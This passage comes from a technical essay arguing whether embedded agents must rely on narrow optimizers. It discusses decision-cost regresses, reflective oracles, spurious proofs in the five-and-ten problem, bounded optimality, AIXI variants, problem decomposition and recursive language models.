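No unit in such a network is an agent, so step 6 holds. Step 7 is more doubtful, because the network may have no part that solves a separate problem.

### Deciding how to decide

Economists ran into a regress when they tried to include the cost of thinking in their models. Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, a 1996 survey of research on people's limited ability to reason, starts with an ordinary problem $P$: choose a decision $X$ to make the payoff $\Pi(X)$ as large as possible. If thinking is costly, the person also faces a second problem, $F(P)$, which is to choose the amount of thinking $T$ that maximizes

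$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pi(X(T))\big] - C\,T,$$

where $X(T)$ is the decision reached after that much thinking and $C$ is the cost of each unit of it.

For example, suppose a teacher can write a timetable with 16 clashes without any thought, and expects to halve the number with each hour of work. She values an hour of her time as much as removing three clashes.

| Hours of work | Expected clashes | Cost of the time, in clashes | Total |
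|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

She should stop after two hours. But working this out took her some time, which the table doesn't include. Including it gives a third problem, $F(F(P))$, which also takes time to solve, and so on.

Conlisk concludes that escaping the regress seems to require something other than optimization, such as learning or adaptation, and quotes the economist Leif Johansen: "At some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds." In practice, Conlisk recommends considering only $P$ and $F(P)$. This supports step 6 but weakens step 7, because the process that ends the regress isn't an optimizer of any kind.

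Replacing optimization with a rule of thumb doesn't by itself prevent a regress, though. Mongin argues in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* that every principle for making decisions leads to one, since applying the principle is another decision. A rule of thumb ends the regress only if the person follows it without first deciding to.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, concludes, contrary to Conlisk, that economists can keep optimization. Lipman's example is a choice between $100 and a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The person has all the information needed to identify the better option, but doesn't know what the information implies. They could take the $100, take the prize or try to test the number first. They may also be unsure how to test it, which gives them further options, such as buying a book of algorithms.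 Those options can bring new uncertainty, which can lead to more options, and this can keep repeating.

Lipman proves that this expansion eventually stops, although it may take more steps than any ordinary infinite sequence has. It ends at a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way the person could reduce their uncertainty about the options in the set. An economist can then assume, without contradiction, that the person picks whichever option seems best to them.

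But the economist goes through the sequence, not the person choosing. Lipman shows that a consistent description of the person exists, but not how someone with limited time would compute which option seems best. That computation would still take steps, and the regress argument is about those steps. Lipman also points out that no procedure in the final set can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

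The economists' regress also raises the question of what would make it rational to stop at some finite point, as people do every day. Lin asks this in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*. The regress argument about agents does not depend on the answer, because it relies only on the fact that agents stop.

### From "improve the school" to a list of rooms

Demski and Garrabrant hold that thinking has no indivisible basic act, so intelligence has to be built from parts that aren't intelligent. They imagine an agent that builds houses and gives one of its parts the job of designing the stairs. That part should take into account that the stairs are for a house. But if it took on the whole goal of building a good house, the agent would contain a second house-builder, which would presumably need a third to design its stairs.

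The obvious solution they suggest is to have the part search through possible stairs without being an agent that cares about stairs. Chess programs have a similar structure, since they choose moves in a real game by searching through positions that mostly never occur. However, a powerful enough search might still produce something with goals of its own.

Suppose a school's governors tell an AI agent built along these lines to improve the school. It first considers what to work on this term, such as homework, staffing or the timetable. It compares these options by how the school would turn out, including how parents and teachers would react to a proposal from an AI system that makes choices the way this one does. It decides to work on the timetable.

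Next, the agent must decide which timetable to submit. As in the earlier school example, the head predicts the draft by running an equivalent program, so the agent leaves sport on Friday.

The problem is now to find the timetable with the fewest clashes, given that sport stays on Friday. It reflects the head only through that fixed entry, which a search program can keep without any information about why it is there. At this point the criterion no longer refers to anything outside the timetable.

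| Question | What makes an answer good | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| What should the agent work on? | how the school does, with the agent in it | agentic |
| Which timetable should it submit? | clashes in use, given the head's forecast | agentic |
| Which timetable with sport on Friday has the fewest clashes? | clashes on paper | narrow |
| Which class gets which room on Thursday at nine? | number of classes with a suitable room | narrow |
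| Can art use the hall? | the program only looks it up | not an optimizer |

The question about rooms goes to a matching routine. Suppose that art can use the laboratory, the studio or the hall, chemistry can use only the laboratory, and history can use only the studio. The routine takes the classes one at a time:

1. It puts art in the laboratory.
2. Chemistry has to have the laboratory, so the routine looks for somewhere else to put art. It moves art to the studio and gives chemistry the laboratory.
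3. History has to have the studio, so it moves art again, this time to the hall, and gives history the studio.

All three classes now have rooms, which is the best possible score. The routine used only a list of which classes fit in which rooms.

The timetabling program uses the room list to finish its timetable, and the agent submits the result as its draft. The agent had to decide that sport should stay on Friday before it handed the problem over, because nothing in the lower steps could have established that. It also had to decide when to hand the problem over, and it could have spent a long time working out how to make that decision. In a real system, an engineer would probably have made it in advance.

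The agent needs steps like the one in the last row, because it has to look things up, add and compare. But it doesn't need to search for a timetable or for rooms. It could instead submit last year's timetable with a few fixed corrections. The school would probably have more clashes, but the agent would still choose what to submit based on how the submission would affect a school that includes the agent.

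## Whether self-reference leads to an infinite regress

An agent can get stuck just by trying to predict the world it lives in. The most direct way to predict a world is to simulate it, but if the world contains the agent, the simulation has to run the agent too. In the earlier notation, where `world()` calls `agent()` and returns a score, the two programs would look like this:

```
def agent():
    score = world()
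    return 1 if score > 0 else 2

def world():
    choice = agent()
    return payoff(choice)
```

`agent()` runs `world()` to choose an action, and `world()` runs `agent()` to find the score. That second call to `agent()` runs `world()` again, so no call ever finishes, however fast the computer is.

Two agents that simulate each other get stuck in the same way, and better prediction might not help them. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows this with the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. If the first is going to play heads, the second will play tails. But the first will foresee this and play tails too, so the second will switch to heads. No pair of choices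 would let both programs predict correctly and play to win.

More powerful machines have the same problem. In computer science, an *oracle* is a hypothetical device that solves problems no ordinary program can solve, such as determining whether any given program will eventually stop. A machine with this oracle could predict every ordinary program, but not every machine with the same oracle. Demski and Garrabrant describe a hierarchy in which each type of machine can predict the types below it but not all machines of its own type.

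These are problems with particular methods of prediction, whereas the regress argument is meant to show that any agent in a complex world has to rely on narrow optimizers at some point. We can test that claim by looking at methods that do finish and checking whether they finish by relying on a narrow optimizer.

### Referring to a program without running it

A program can contain a full description of itself without containing an endless series of copies. This line of Python prints its own source code:

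```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first half of the program stores a template with a slot in it, marked `%r`. The second half puts the template into its own slot, adds quotation marks, and prints the result. The doubled `%%` comes out as a single `%`. This technique, called *quining*, can also give two programs access to each other's source code. The program above finishes after two instructions, so self-reference alone doesn't cause a regress.

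Slepnev's proof-searching agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* avoids an infinite regress by reasoning about its own code and the world's code without running either. The *five-and-ten problem* shows how a similar agent can go wrong.

In Demski and Garrabrant's version, `universe()` pays $5 if the agent outputs 5 and $10 if it outputs 10. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if `agent()` = 5 then `universe()` = *x*, and if `agent()` = 10 then `universe()` = *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10. If the agent searches for long enough, it always outputs 5, even though that is obviously the worse choice.

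The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If $\Box P$ means "$P$ is provable", the theorem says

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

If the system can prove that a proof of $P$ would imply $P$, then it can prove $P$. Let $P$ be the statement from the agent's search with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0, in which the payoff for 10 is 0.

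1. Suppose $P$ has a proof that the agent can find.
2. The agent finds it. Since 5 is larger than 0, the agent outputs 5.
3. The universe then outputs 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent doesn't output 10, so the second half of $P$ has a false condition. Logic counts any such statement as true.
5. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. The formal system can go through this reasoning itself, because it depends only on the code of the two programs.
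6. By Löb's theorem, $P$ has a proof.
7. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that taking it would pay nothing. It can prove this only because it isn't going to take the $10. Thinking for longer wouldn't help, since the proof is valid. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of proof a *spurious proof*.

Another version of the agent looks at short proofs first and acts on whichever payoffs it proves. It takes the $10 here, because the genuine proof is very short. But if someone replaces the universe with a complicated program that does the same thing, the genuine proof gets much longer and the spurious one hardly does, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

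Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the problem. A comment on Slepnev's post describes a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. An agent is 99 percent sure that action 1 would yield 1 and that action 2 would yield 5, so it takes action 2. The first belief, written as an "if" statement, is then true because the agent didn't take action 1. The second is true as well, so checking whether the beliefs are true would not reveal the mistake.

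An agent can learn the consequences of its actions from experience if it sometimes acts at random, in a way it can't predict. But it can also learn the wrong lesson from random actions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might benefit the agent because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but an agent that stole habitually wouldn't get the job.

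In all these cases the agent reaches a decision. Its proof search ends in a narrow task, which is to find a string of symbols that a proof checker accepts. Whether a string passes doesn't depend on what the agent will do with it. So proof search fits the regress argument well, including the claim about narrow optimizers. The five-and-ten problem shows only that an agent can answer a narrow question correctly and still use the answer to make a bad choice.

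### Fixed points instead of simulations

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the endless hierarchy with a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about machines that can use the same oracle. Each question is whether a given machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is less, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

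The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with a probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so the answer should have been yes. Now suppose the oracle answers yes with probability $q$. The machine outputs 1 with probability $1-q$, and the rules require

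$$q = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1-q > \tfrac12, \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-q < \tfrac12, \\ \text{any value from 0 to 1} & \text{if } 1-q = \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

The only solution is $q = \tfrac12$. This is a fixed point because an oracle that answers this way gets the same value back when it applies the rules to its own answers.

Without random answers there would be no solution. As $q$ rises from 0 to 1, the answer that the rules require would jump from 1 to 0 at $q = 1/2$ without ever equaling $q$. Random answers allow every value from 0 to 1 at that point, including $1/2$, so the required answer can equal $q$ there. Fallenstein and colleagues generalize this idea with an extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, proving that some oracle satisfies the rules for all machines and all questions at once.

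An agent with this oracle can choose between two actions by asking one question. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the expected values of actions 0 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Define a machine $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2},$$

which is greater than one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks whether $E$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. Suppose action 0 pays $20, worth 1 on the scale, and action 1 pays $15, worth 0.75. Then $E$ outputs 1 with probability 0.375, the oracle answers no, and the agent takes the $20.

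The world can contain other agents of the same kind without causing a loop, because each agent only asks the oracle a question. In Matching Pennies, they each play heads half the time. More generally, such agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles in the same way for games with a sequence of moves.

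Avoiding the infinite regress doesn't settle how an agent should treat its copies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, so two identical agents with a reflective oracle both defect. Each chooses its action as if the other's would stay the same.

Reflective oracles are the best counterexample to the regress argument, because they let an agent get the answer to an agentic question in one step, without a narrow optimizer. But a reflective oracle is more powerful than any computer, and the argument assumed that no computer works this way. At best, some reflective oracles are *limit computable* (Kusum, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*), meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, but nobody can tell in general how close a guess is.

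A computer can do better when the set of questions is limited. Suppose there are $n$ questions about machines, and each machine asks the oracle only about the others or itself, at most $B$ times. Fallenstein and colleagues turn these questions into a game with $n(2B+1)$ players, whose Nash equilibria give suitable answers. The contradictory machine above asks one question once, so its game has three players. Finding an equilibrium is a narrow problem, since whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium depends only on the payoffs. An agent may therefore need a narrow optimizer if it has to compute a fixed point, but not if the fixed point is supplied.

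### Recursion with a limit

Programmers usually prevent endless recursion with a counter. If an agent has a budget of $k$ steps, it can simulate a world in which the other player has a budget of $k-1$, and so on down to zero, where the program returns a fixed answer. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that an imperfect predictor could reason about other predictors to a similarly limited depth, and compare this to what economists call k-level reasoning.

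Suppose both players in Matching Pennies choose heads when their budget is zero. With a larger budget, each player considers what the other would choose with one step less. The first player copies that choice, and the second does the opposite.

| Budget | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads |
| 1 | heads | tails |
| 2 | tails | tails |
| 3 | tails | heads |
| 4 | heads | heads |

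The pattern repeats every four steps, so increasing the budget never settles the answer. Players with equal budgets can also misjudge each other, because each assumes the other has one step fewer. With a budget of 1 each, for example, the first player expects heads and gets tails.

Other problems do settle down, as the forecast that started at 0.9 did when the forecaster kept correcting it.

The recursion in Matching Pennies ends with a stored answer, which isn't an optimizer. It could also end with a narrow optimizer. In the school whose head forecasts the timetable, a teacher with no budget might return timetable A, the draft with the fewest clashes on paper. The head would expect A, and a teacher who took that expectation as given would still choose A, whatever her budget. The school would end up with three clashes instead of one. Recursion with a limit therefore has to end with something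 non-agentic, but not necessarily with a narrow optimizer.

### Answers learned in advance

A program whose only instruction is "return B" does very well in that school. The head runs it and expects B, so the school has one clash. The program doesn't search or simulate anything, because its answer is already written into it.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* applies this idea to machine learning. A *direct optimizer* searches for the best response to each situation as it comes up, as a chess program does when it searches through possible continuations. An *amortized optimizer* uses a function it has already learned to go straight from situations to responses. Training the function takes a lot of computing, but it can then be used many times with little computing each time. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best response, while an amortized one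 would only match the data it learned from as well as possible. A chess program that searches needs just the rules and a lot of computing, but one that relies on a learned function has to see millions of games.

Meulemans and colleagues point out that a neural network trained on records of agents predicting one another always returns a prediction. It doesn't have to simulate the agents, so it can't get stuck in an endless regress of predictions about predictions. Its prediction may be wrong, but extra reasoning can improve it even without new information, because the network gets more computation.

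A frozen policy, meaning a learned rule that no longer changes, avoids the regress when it acts because it only applies a function, which is closer to looking up an answer than to optimizing. Most of the optimization took place during training, when another process adjusted the network to improve its score.

However, a learned function may contain a search. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* suggests that, for some problems, a network may best produce the right answer by solving the problem internally. The post says a powerful search is unlikely within a single pass through a network, because the number of steps is fixed and the network can't easily branch or repeat steps. But it notes that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems in a single pass, possibly by improving an answer internally, step by step. A model can also carry intermediate results forward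 in the text it writes, as today's leading models do when they reason at length before answering.

Many systems combine the two methods. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, but uses learned functions to suggest promising ones and to estimate who is winning. The post also describes people as hybrids, who act mostly out of habit on familiar tasks or when distracted, and plan more when a task is new and they have the energy.

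Meulemans and colleagues' theoretical agents can also combine learning with a short search. An agent looks one step ahead and uses a learned model of its own behaviour to estimate what follows. As the model learns from the agent's improved choices, it comes to include one step of planning, so looking one step ahead then amounts to planning two steps, and so on. But the proof that this approaches full planning relies on a condition, and Meulemans and colleagues show that the condition does not hold for the very broad predictors they use later.

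### Choosing the program from outside

Somebody has to discover that "return B" is a good program. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, treat this as the main problem. They argue that no agent can always take the best action in a non-trivial environment, because choosing takes time. A chess program that is sure to find the best move eventually may take $10^{50}$ times too long. Deciding how best to use that time leads to the regress that economists encountered, and is often harder than the original problem.

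Russell and Subramanian escape this regress by optimizing the program instead of each decision. They call an agent *bounded-optimal* if its program does at least as well in its environment as any other program that its machine could run. If $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that a machine $M$ can run, and $V(l, M, E)$ measures how well things go when $M$ runs program $l$ in environment $E$, then the best program is

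$$l^* = \underset{l \in \mathcal{L}_M}{\arg\max}\; V(l, M, E).$$

This score already includes the cost of thinking, since the environment keeps changing while the program works.

In one of their examples, a letter arrives every two seconds, and a mail-sorting machine can run either of two programs. One reads every address correctly but takes three seconds per letter, so it can handle only two letters out of every three. The other takes one second and reads 90 percent of addresses correctly. The faster program is better despite its mistakes, because it sorts 90 percent of the letters correctly instead of 67 percent.

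A bounded-optimal program can be a stored table, a search or a mixture of the two. The definition doesn't require the program to contain a narrow optimizer or to consider how much to think. The designer does the optimizing, by comparing programs from outside the environment. The designer's criterion applies to a world that contains each candidate program but not the designer, so the criterion isn't agentic.

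This works well for mail sorting, where the letters don't depend on how engineers choose programs. But Demski and Garrabrant argue that anyone who can plug different agents into a problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the difficulty. An embedded agent can't step outside its world to make that separation. If the head of the school could predict how designers choose timetabling programs, the designers would be part of the problem too and would face the same question as the agent. Bounded optimality therefore shows that an agent doesn't have to solve its own design problem, as long as someone outside its world can solve it.

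### AIXI and its embedded variants

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is neither a counterexample to the regress argument nor evidence for it. AIXI chooses each action by considering every possible sequence of actions and responses up to some final step, so its recursion always ends. But because AIXI is uncomputable, it never has to predict a world that contains it, so its success doesn't show that an agent within the world it predicts could be perfectly rational without a regress.

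Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, a self-predicting variant of AIXI that treats its actions and observations as a single sequence, as if the same laws produced both. It predicts this sequence by Solomonoff's method, which gives some weight to every computable pattern and more to simpler ones.

Wyeth and Hutter tried joint AIXI on an extremely simple environment that repeats the agent's last action back to it. A person would soon notice the pattern, and ordinary AIXI's predictor learns it too. But they prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor fails to learn it, and the total probability it gives to the correct responses falls towards zero.

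The result shows a failure to learn rather than an infinite regress, and it depends on an adversary choosing the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so nobody knows whether it would fail in practice. The predictor fails partly because Solomonoff's probabilities can add up to less than one, since some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to one lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment, but whether a similar result holds for random environments is an open problem.

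Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, because it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. They think its main limitation is that it needs unlimited computing power.

Kusum's result shows how reflective oracles help with learning. Consider a sequence in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule, for the same reason as joint AIXI. The reflective predictor, $\xi$, is one of the hypotheses in its own class, so that class also contains a hypothesis that follows the copying rule for even bits and uses $\xi$'s own predictions for odd bits. Kusum proves that no hypothesis in the class can beat $\xi$ by more than a fixed total amount. This hypothesis ties with $\xi$ on the odd bits, so the limit applies to the even ones:

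$$\sum_{\text{even } t \le n} -\ln \xi(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \;\le\; (K + C)\ln 2,$$

where $x_t$ is the bit at position $t$, $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the hypothesis in terms of $\xi$'s predictions, and $C$ is a constant. No term on the left can be negative, and the limit stays the same however long the sequence gets. So the terms must shrink towards zero, which means that $\xi$ becomes nearly certain of the even bits. The proof works only because other hypotheses can refer to the predictor itself.

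Meulemans and colleagues consider a related regress between agents that learn about each other. Suppose each of two agents has a list of policies that the other might follow. If the first agent's best policy isn't on the second agent's list, the second can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs, and possibly its best policy, which the first agent then has to add to its list. Ending this process requires a set of possibilities that already includes the agents who use it.

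They use a new kind of oracle to prove that such a set exists. The oracle answers questions about a predictor that averages over possible universes, including universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. In any of these universes, the predictor almost surely eventually becomes accurate. The agents don't have to simulate each other, because the predictor they consult is a fixed point of their mutual predictions.

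This also requires an oracle that no computer can implement. The agents can do unlimited ordinary computation but can query the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. They must also all start with the same prior beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles, which are also uncomputable, would remove both restrictions.

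Even these agents can hold false beliefs that they never correct. An agent might believe that departing from its usual policy would be evidence that it lives in a terrible universe. It would then never depart from the policy, so it would never find out that the belief is false. Like the agent in the five-and-ten problem, it avoids an action because it is wrong about what would follow.

### The strongest version of the argument

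Self-reference matters less to the regress argument than the LessWrong reply suggests. The regress comes from judging every intermediate result by its effects, so the adding routine that chose its totals by their consequences would never finish even if nothing else in the world contained a copy of it. Copies cause other problems, such as endless simulation and spurious proofs.

The argument is strongest when limited to agents that work out their choices as they go, in finite time, on ordinary computers. This leaves out frozen policies that only apply a learned function, programs that an outside designer chose, and agents with a reflective oracle. The remaining agents must accept some intermediate results without asking what would happen if they produced different ones.

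Some of those results may come from arithmetic or a stored table, but in the real world the agent very plausibly has to search for at least one of them. If so, the search must compare possible answers by their own features, since the agent doesn't judge that result by its effects, and this makes the search a narrow optimizer.

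## What splitting a problem saves and what it loses

The regress argument is about what an agent needs in order to act at all. Even if an agent could act without narrow optimizers, it would still have a separate reason to isolate parts of its problem, because searching a small problem can take millions of times less computation than searching the large one it came from.

### Turning a product into a sum

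Suppose a school has to schedule twelve lessons, each in one of ten time slots. There are $10^{12}$ possible timetables, and a program that checks a million a second would take eleven and a half days to check them all. Now suppose the lessons belong to three departments, with four lessons each, which have no teachers, rooms or pupils in common. The program can then search each department separately. Each search covers $10^4$ arrangements, so the three cover $3 \times 10^4$ and take 0.03 seconds.

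In general, a search with $b$ options at each of $d$ steps has $b^d$ paths. If the problem splits into $k$ independent parts of equal length, the number falls to

$$k\,b^{d/k}.$$

Searching everything at once multiplies the possibilities of the parts, while separate searches only add them.

Real departments usually share something. Suppose these three share a hall that only one of them can use each day. There are $3^5 = 243$ ways to assign the hall over a week. If the program repeats all three searches for each assignment, it checks 7.29 million arrangements in about seven seconds and still finds the best timetable. If the head assigns the hall by habit instead, the program checks only 30,000 arrangements but may miss the best timetable. The more the departments share, the more combinations the program has to try or ignore.

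A planner can also save time by solving a problem in outline and then filling in the details. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves that this can cut the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution, under assumptions that real problems often don't meet.

### Parts that stay finished

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon explains the advantage of working in parts with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of about 1,000 pieces and have to put their work down when the phone rings. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, so if he puts it down unfinished, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. This takes 111 small assemblies, but when the phone rings he loses at most the one he is working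 on.

Suppose the phone has a one in a hundred chance of ringing each time either man adds a piece. Hora finishes a unit of ten without interruption about 90 percent of the time. Tempus has to add 1,000 pieces in a row, which he manages about once in 23,000 attempts. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. This is too high, because Simon counts each of Hora's attempts as five pieces of work when most of them run to ten. The corrected factor is about 2,000, which is still large enough to put Tempus out of business.

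*The Architecture of Complexity* also gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who can only try complete combinations will need $5 \times 10^{19}$ attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in all. Separate dials don't help the thief without the clicks. Solving part of a problem separately saves work only if the solver can tell from that part alone when its answer is right, which a narrow criterion makes possible.

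Few systems can be divided into separate parts as cleanly as the dials. Simon called the more common kind *nearly decomposable*. *Complex systems* (2011) explains that the parts of such a system affect each other only slightly compared with the workings of the whole. Over a short period, each part behaves almost independently. Moving a chemistry lesson, for example, disturbs the other chemistry lessons immediately, but it may affect the history department only through the yearly allocation of rooms. Someone who plans chemistry separately will be nearly right for a while, but will need to look at the whole school again once the small effects have added up.

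### Subgoals that undo each other

Hora's units stay together once he has built them. *Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) describes the corresponding condition for problems. A set of subgoals is *serializable* if someone can achieve them in some order without having to undo one to achieve another. Stacking blocks meets this condition because the stack can be built from the bottom up. Someone who first puts the top block on the middle one must take it off again to move the middle one into place.

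Rubik's Cube has no known useful set of serializable subgoals. After placing a few of the small cubes, a person generally has to move them again to place the rest, and every published solution Korf knew of did this. The puzzle also has no sign of progress like the clicks of the faulty safe. Korf computed how far each state was from the solution in a simpler version, with two small cubes along each edge and 3,674,160 possible states. He then tested four plausible measures of progress, such as the number of small cubes in the right place. None of them picked out states that were even one move closer to the solution than average, and the states that looked nearly solved were further away than average.

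Subgoals of the form "get one move closer to the solution" would be serializable, but they don't help, because the only known way to tell whether a move achieves one is an exhaustive search. On the full Rubik's Cube, which has about $4 \times 10^{19}$ states, this search would take 700,000 years on average at a million twists a second.

Korf's remedy is a *macro*, a fixed sequence of moves that disturbs the finished part of the puzzle, then restores it with one more subgoal achieved. *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* (Korf, 1982) describes a program that found 238 macros in about 15 minutes. With these in a table, it could solve the cube from any position without searching, in about 90 moves on average. The table is small because the number of macros is the sum of the possibilities for each subgoal, while the number of states is their product. The three departments were quick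 to search for the same reason.

Splitting a problem into subgoals makes the solution longer. On the eight-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame, solutions built from macros took 39 moves on average, while the shortest possible solutions took 22. Korf proves that the solution's length is at most the length of the shortest solution multiplied by the number of subgoals.

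Other ways of splitting a problem have no such limit. *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (Backstrom and Jonsson, 1995) constructs a family of problems in which the order of the subgoals makes an enormous difference. One of them is like a row of light switches in pairs. All the switches start off, and the aim is to turn on both switches in the last pair. The switches in the first pair always work. In each later pair, the left switch works only while both switches in the previous pair are off, and the right switch works only while both are on.

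With three pairs, a planner that always deals with the left switch first can flip the last left switch immediately, because the second pair is still off. It then turns on the second pair and flips the last right switch, for a total of six flips. A planner that deals with the right switch first has to turn the second pair on, flip the last right switch, and turn the second pair off before it can flip the last left switch. Each change to the second pair requires two changes to the first, so the work doubles with every extra pair.

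| Pairs of switches | Flips, left switch first | Flips, right switch first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 40 | 2,097,150 |

Both orders pass the usual tests for a good outline, since the planner can always fill in the details without undoing a step of the outline. Backstrom and Jonsson also prove that choosing the best order is NP-hard, even among the orders that one standard planning program would consider. An ordinary planner without an outline can solve the switch problem quickly with a common rule of thumb. The planner with the bad outline does worse because it commits to an order before looking at the details that make the order bad.

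### How people choose subgoals

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, tested whether people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning. In their example, someone leaves work to post a letter but rarely goes straight from work to the post office. If they stop at the same café every morning, planning a route through the café may be easier, even if the walk is a little longer.

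In their model, the value of planning from a place $s$ to a subgoal $z$ is

$$R(s,z) = \mathbb{E}\big[-|\pi| - t\,\big],$$

where $|\pi|$ is the length of the route and $t$ is the time that the search for it takes. A good set of subgoals gives the highest total value over all the trips that the person might have to make. Which subgoals are best depends on the search method. A planner that explores outwards from the starting point saves effort by stopping halfway. A planner that wanders at random does worse with a subgoal, because it might otherwise have reached the destination without passing through that point.

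Correa and colleagues listed all 11,117 connected maps with eight places and randomly selected 30 for the experiment. Each participant learned one map by making 30 longer trips, mixed with short ones so that people wouldn't simply remember the places they had visited most. During a trip, the screen showed only the connections from the current place. Participants then answered questions about ten trips, first naming a place they would visit along the way and later naming a subgoal. Finally, they chose a place for instant teleportation. Of the 952 people who finished, the researchers analyzed the 806 whose routes were reasonably efficient.

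The model based on search effort predicted people's choices better than two rival theories, in which people look for clusters in the map or for a compact description of the best routes. A simple rule of choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places predicted them even better. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like this rule because it takes less computation than calculating search effort. The connection with how people moved was weaker. When a trip had several shortest routes, participants took one through their stated subgoal 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 70.5 percent for a random choice among those routes.

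Getting to the café is a domain-limited subproblem, because whether someone has arrived there doesn't depend on the letter. Choosing the café as a subgoal is less isolated, because a planner with a different search method should choose a different stopping place. A good choice therefore requires some information about the planner.

That information could be a habit rather than the result of a calculation. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained small neural networks to produce shortest routes on the same 30 maps. The networks came to prefer routes through the well-connected places that people choose, although the training weighted all shortest routes for a trip equally. The effect was small but consistent, and it didn't appear in networks trained on random routes. A learner can therefore pick up good subgoals without working out what each one would save.

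### Language models that call themselves

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, so long problems are difficult even when every step is easy. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proposes that a model hand each subproblem to a new copy of itself, which starts with an empty context and returns only its answer. The paper proves that any problem a computer can solve can be split recursively so that each subproblem needs exponentially less active context than a single continuous chain of reasoning.

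A logic puzzle with 30 true-or-false variables has about a billion combinations of values, so a record of every failed attempt could have a billion entries. A recursive solver sets one variable and calls a copy of itself to set the rest in the same way, so the calls end after 30 levels. Each copy needs to read only the puzzle and the values chosen so far. The theorem covers only how much a model has to read at once, and the copies may still have to try a billion combinations between them.

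In the paper's experiment, a three-billion-parameter model trained to reason recursively did much better than frontier language models at this type of puzzle.

The gains on ordinary text are harder to attribute. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2026) kept a long document outside the model and let the model write code that searched it, split it up and called a language model on the pieces. They tested this with GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a context window of 272,000 tokens (short pieces of text), and used the smaller GPT-5-mini to answer the calls. They also tested a version that could use code on the document but couldn't call a language model.

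| Task, scored out of 100 | GPT-5 alone | Code, no calls | Code and calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Combining nearly every entry in a list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.5 |
| Comparing nearly every pair of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the improvement came from keeping the text outside the model. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, the version without calls did better on both. The calls helped GPT-5 most on the last two tasks, where it had to interpret nearly every entry, which code alone couldn't do. So a general-purpose model doesn't always gain by delegating, and it has to learn when to delegate. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, use trial and reward to teach agents when and how to delegate to copies of themselves.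 The trained agents could handle much harder tasks than those they trained on, and sometimes finished sooner than a single agent.

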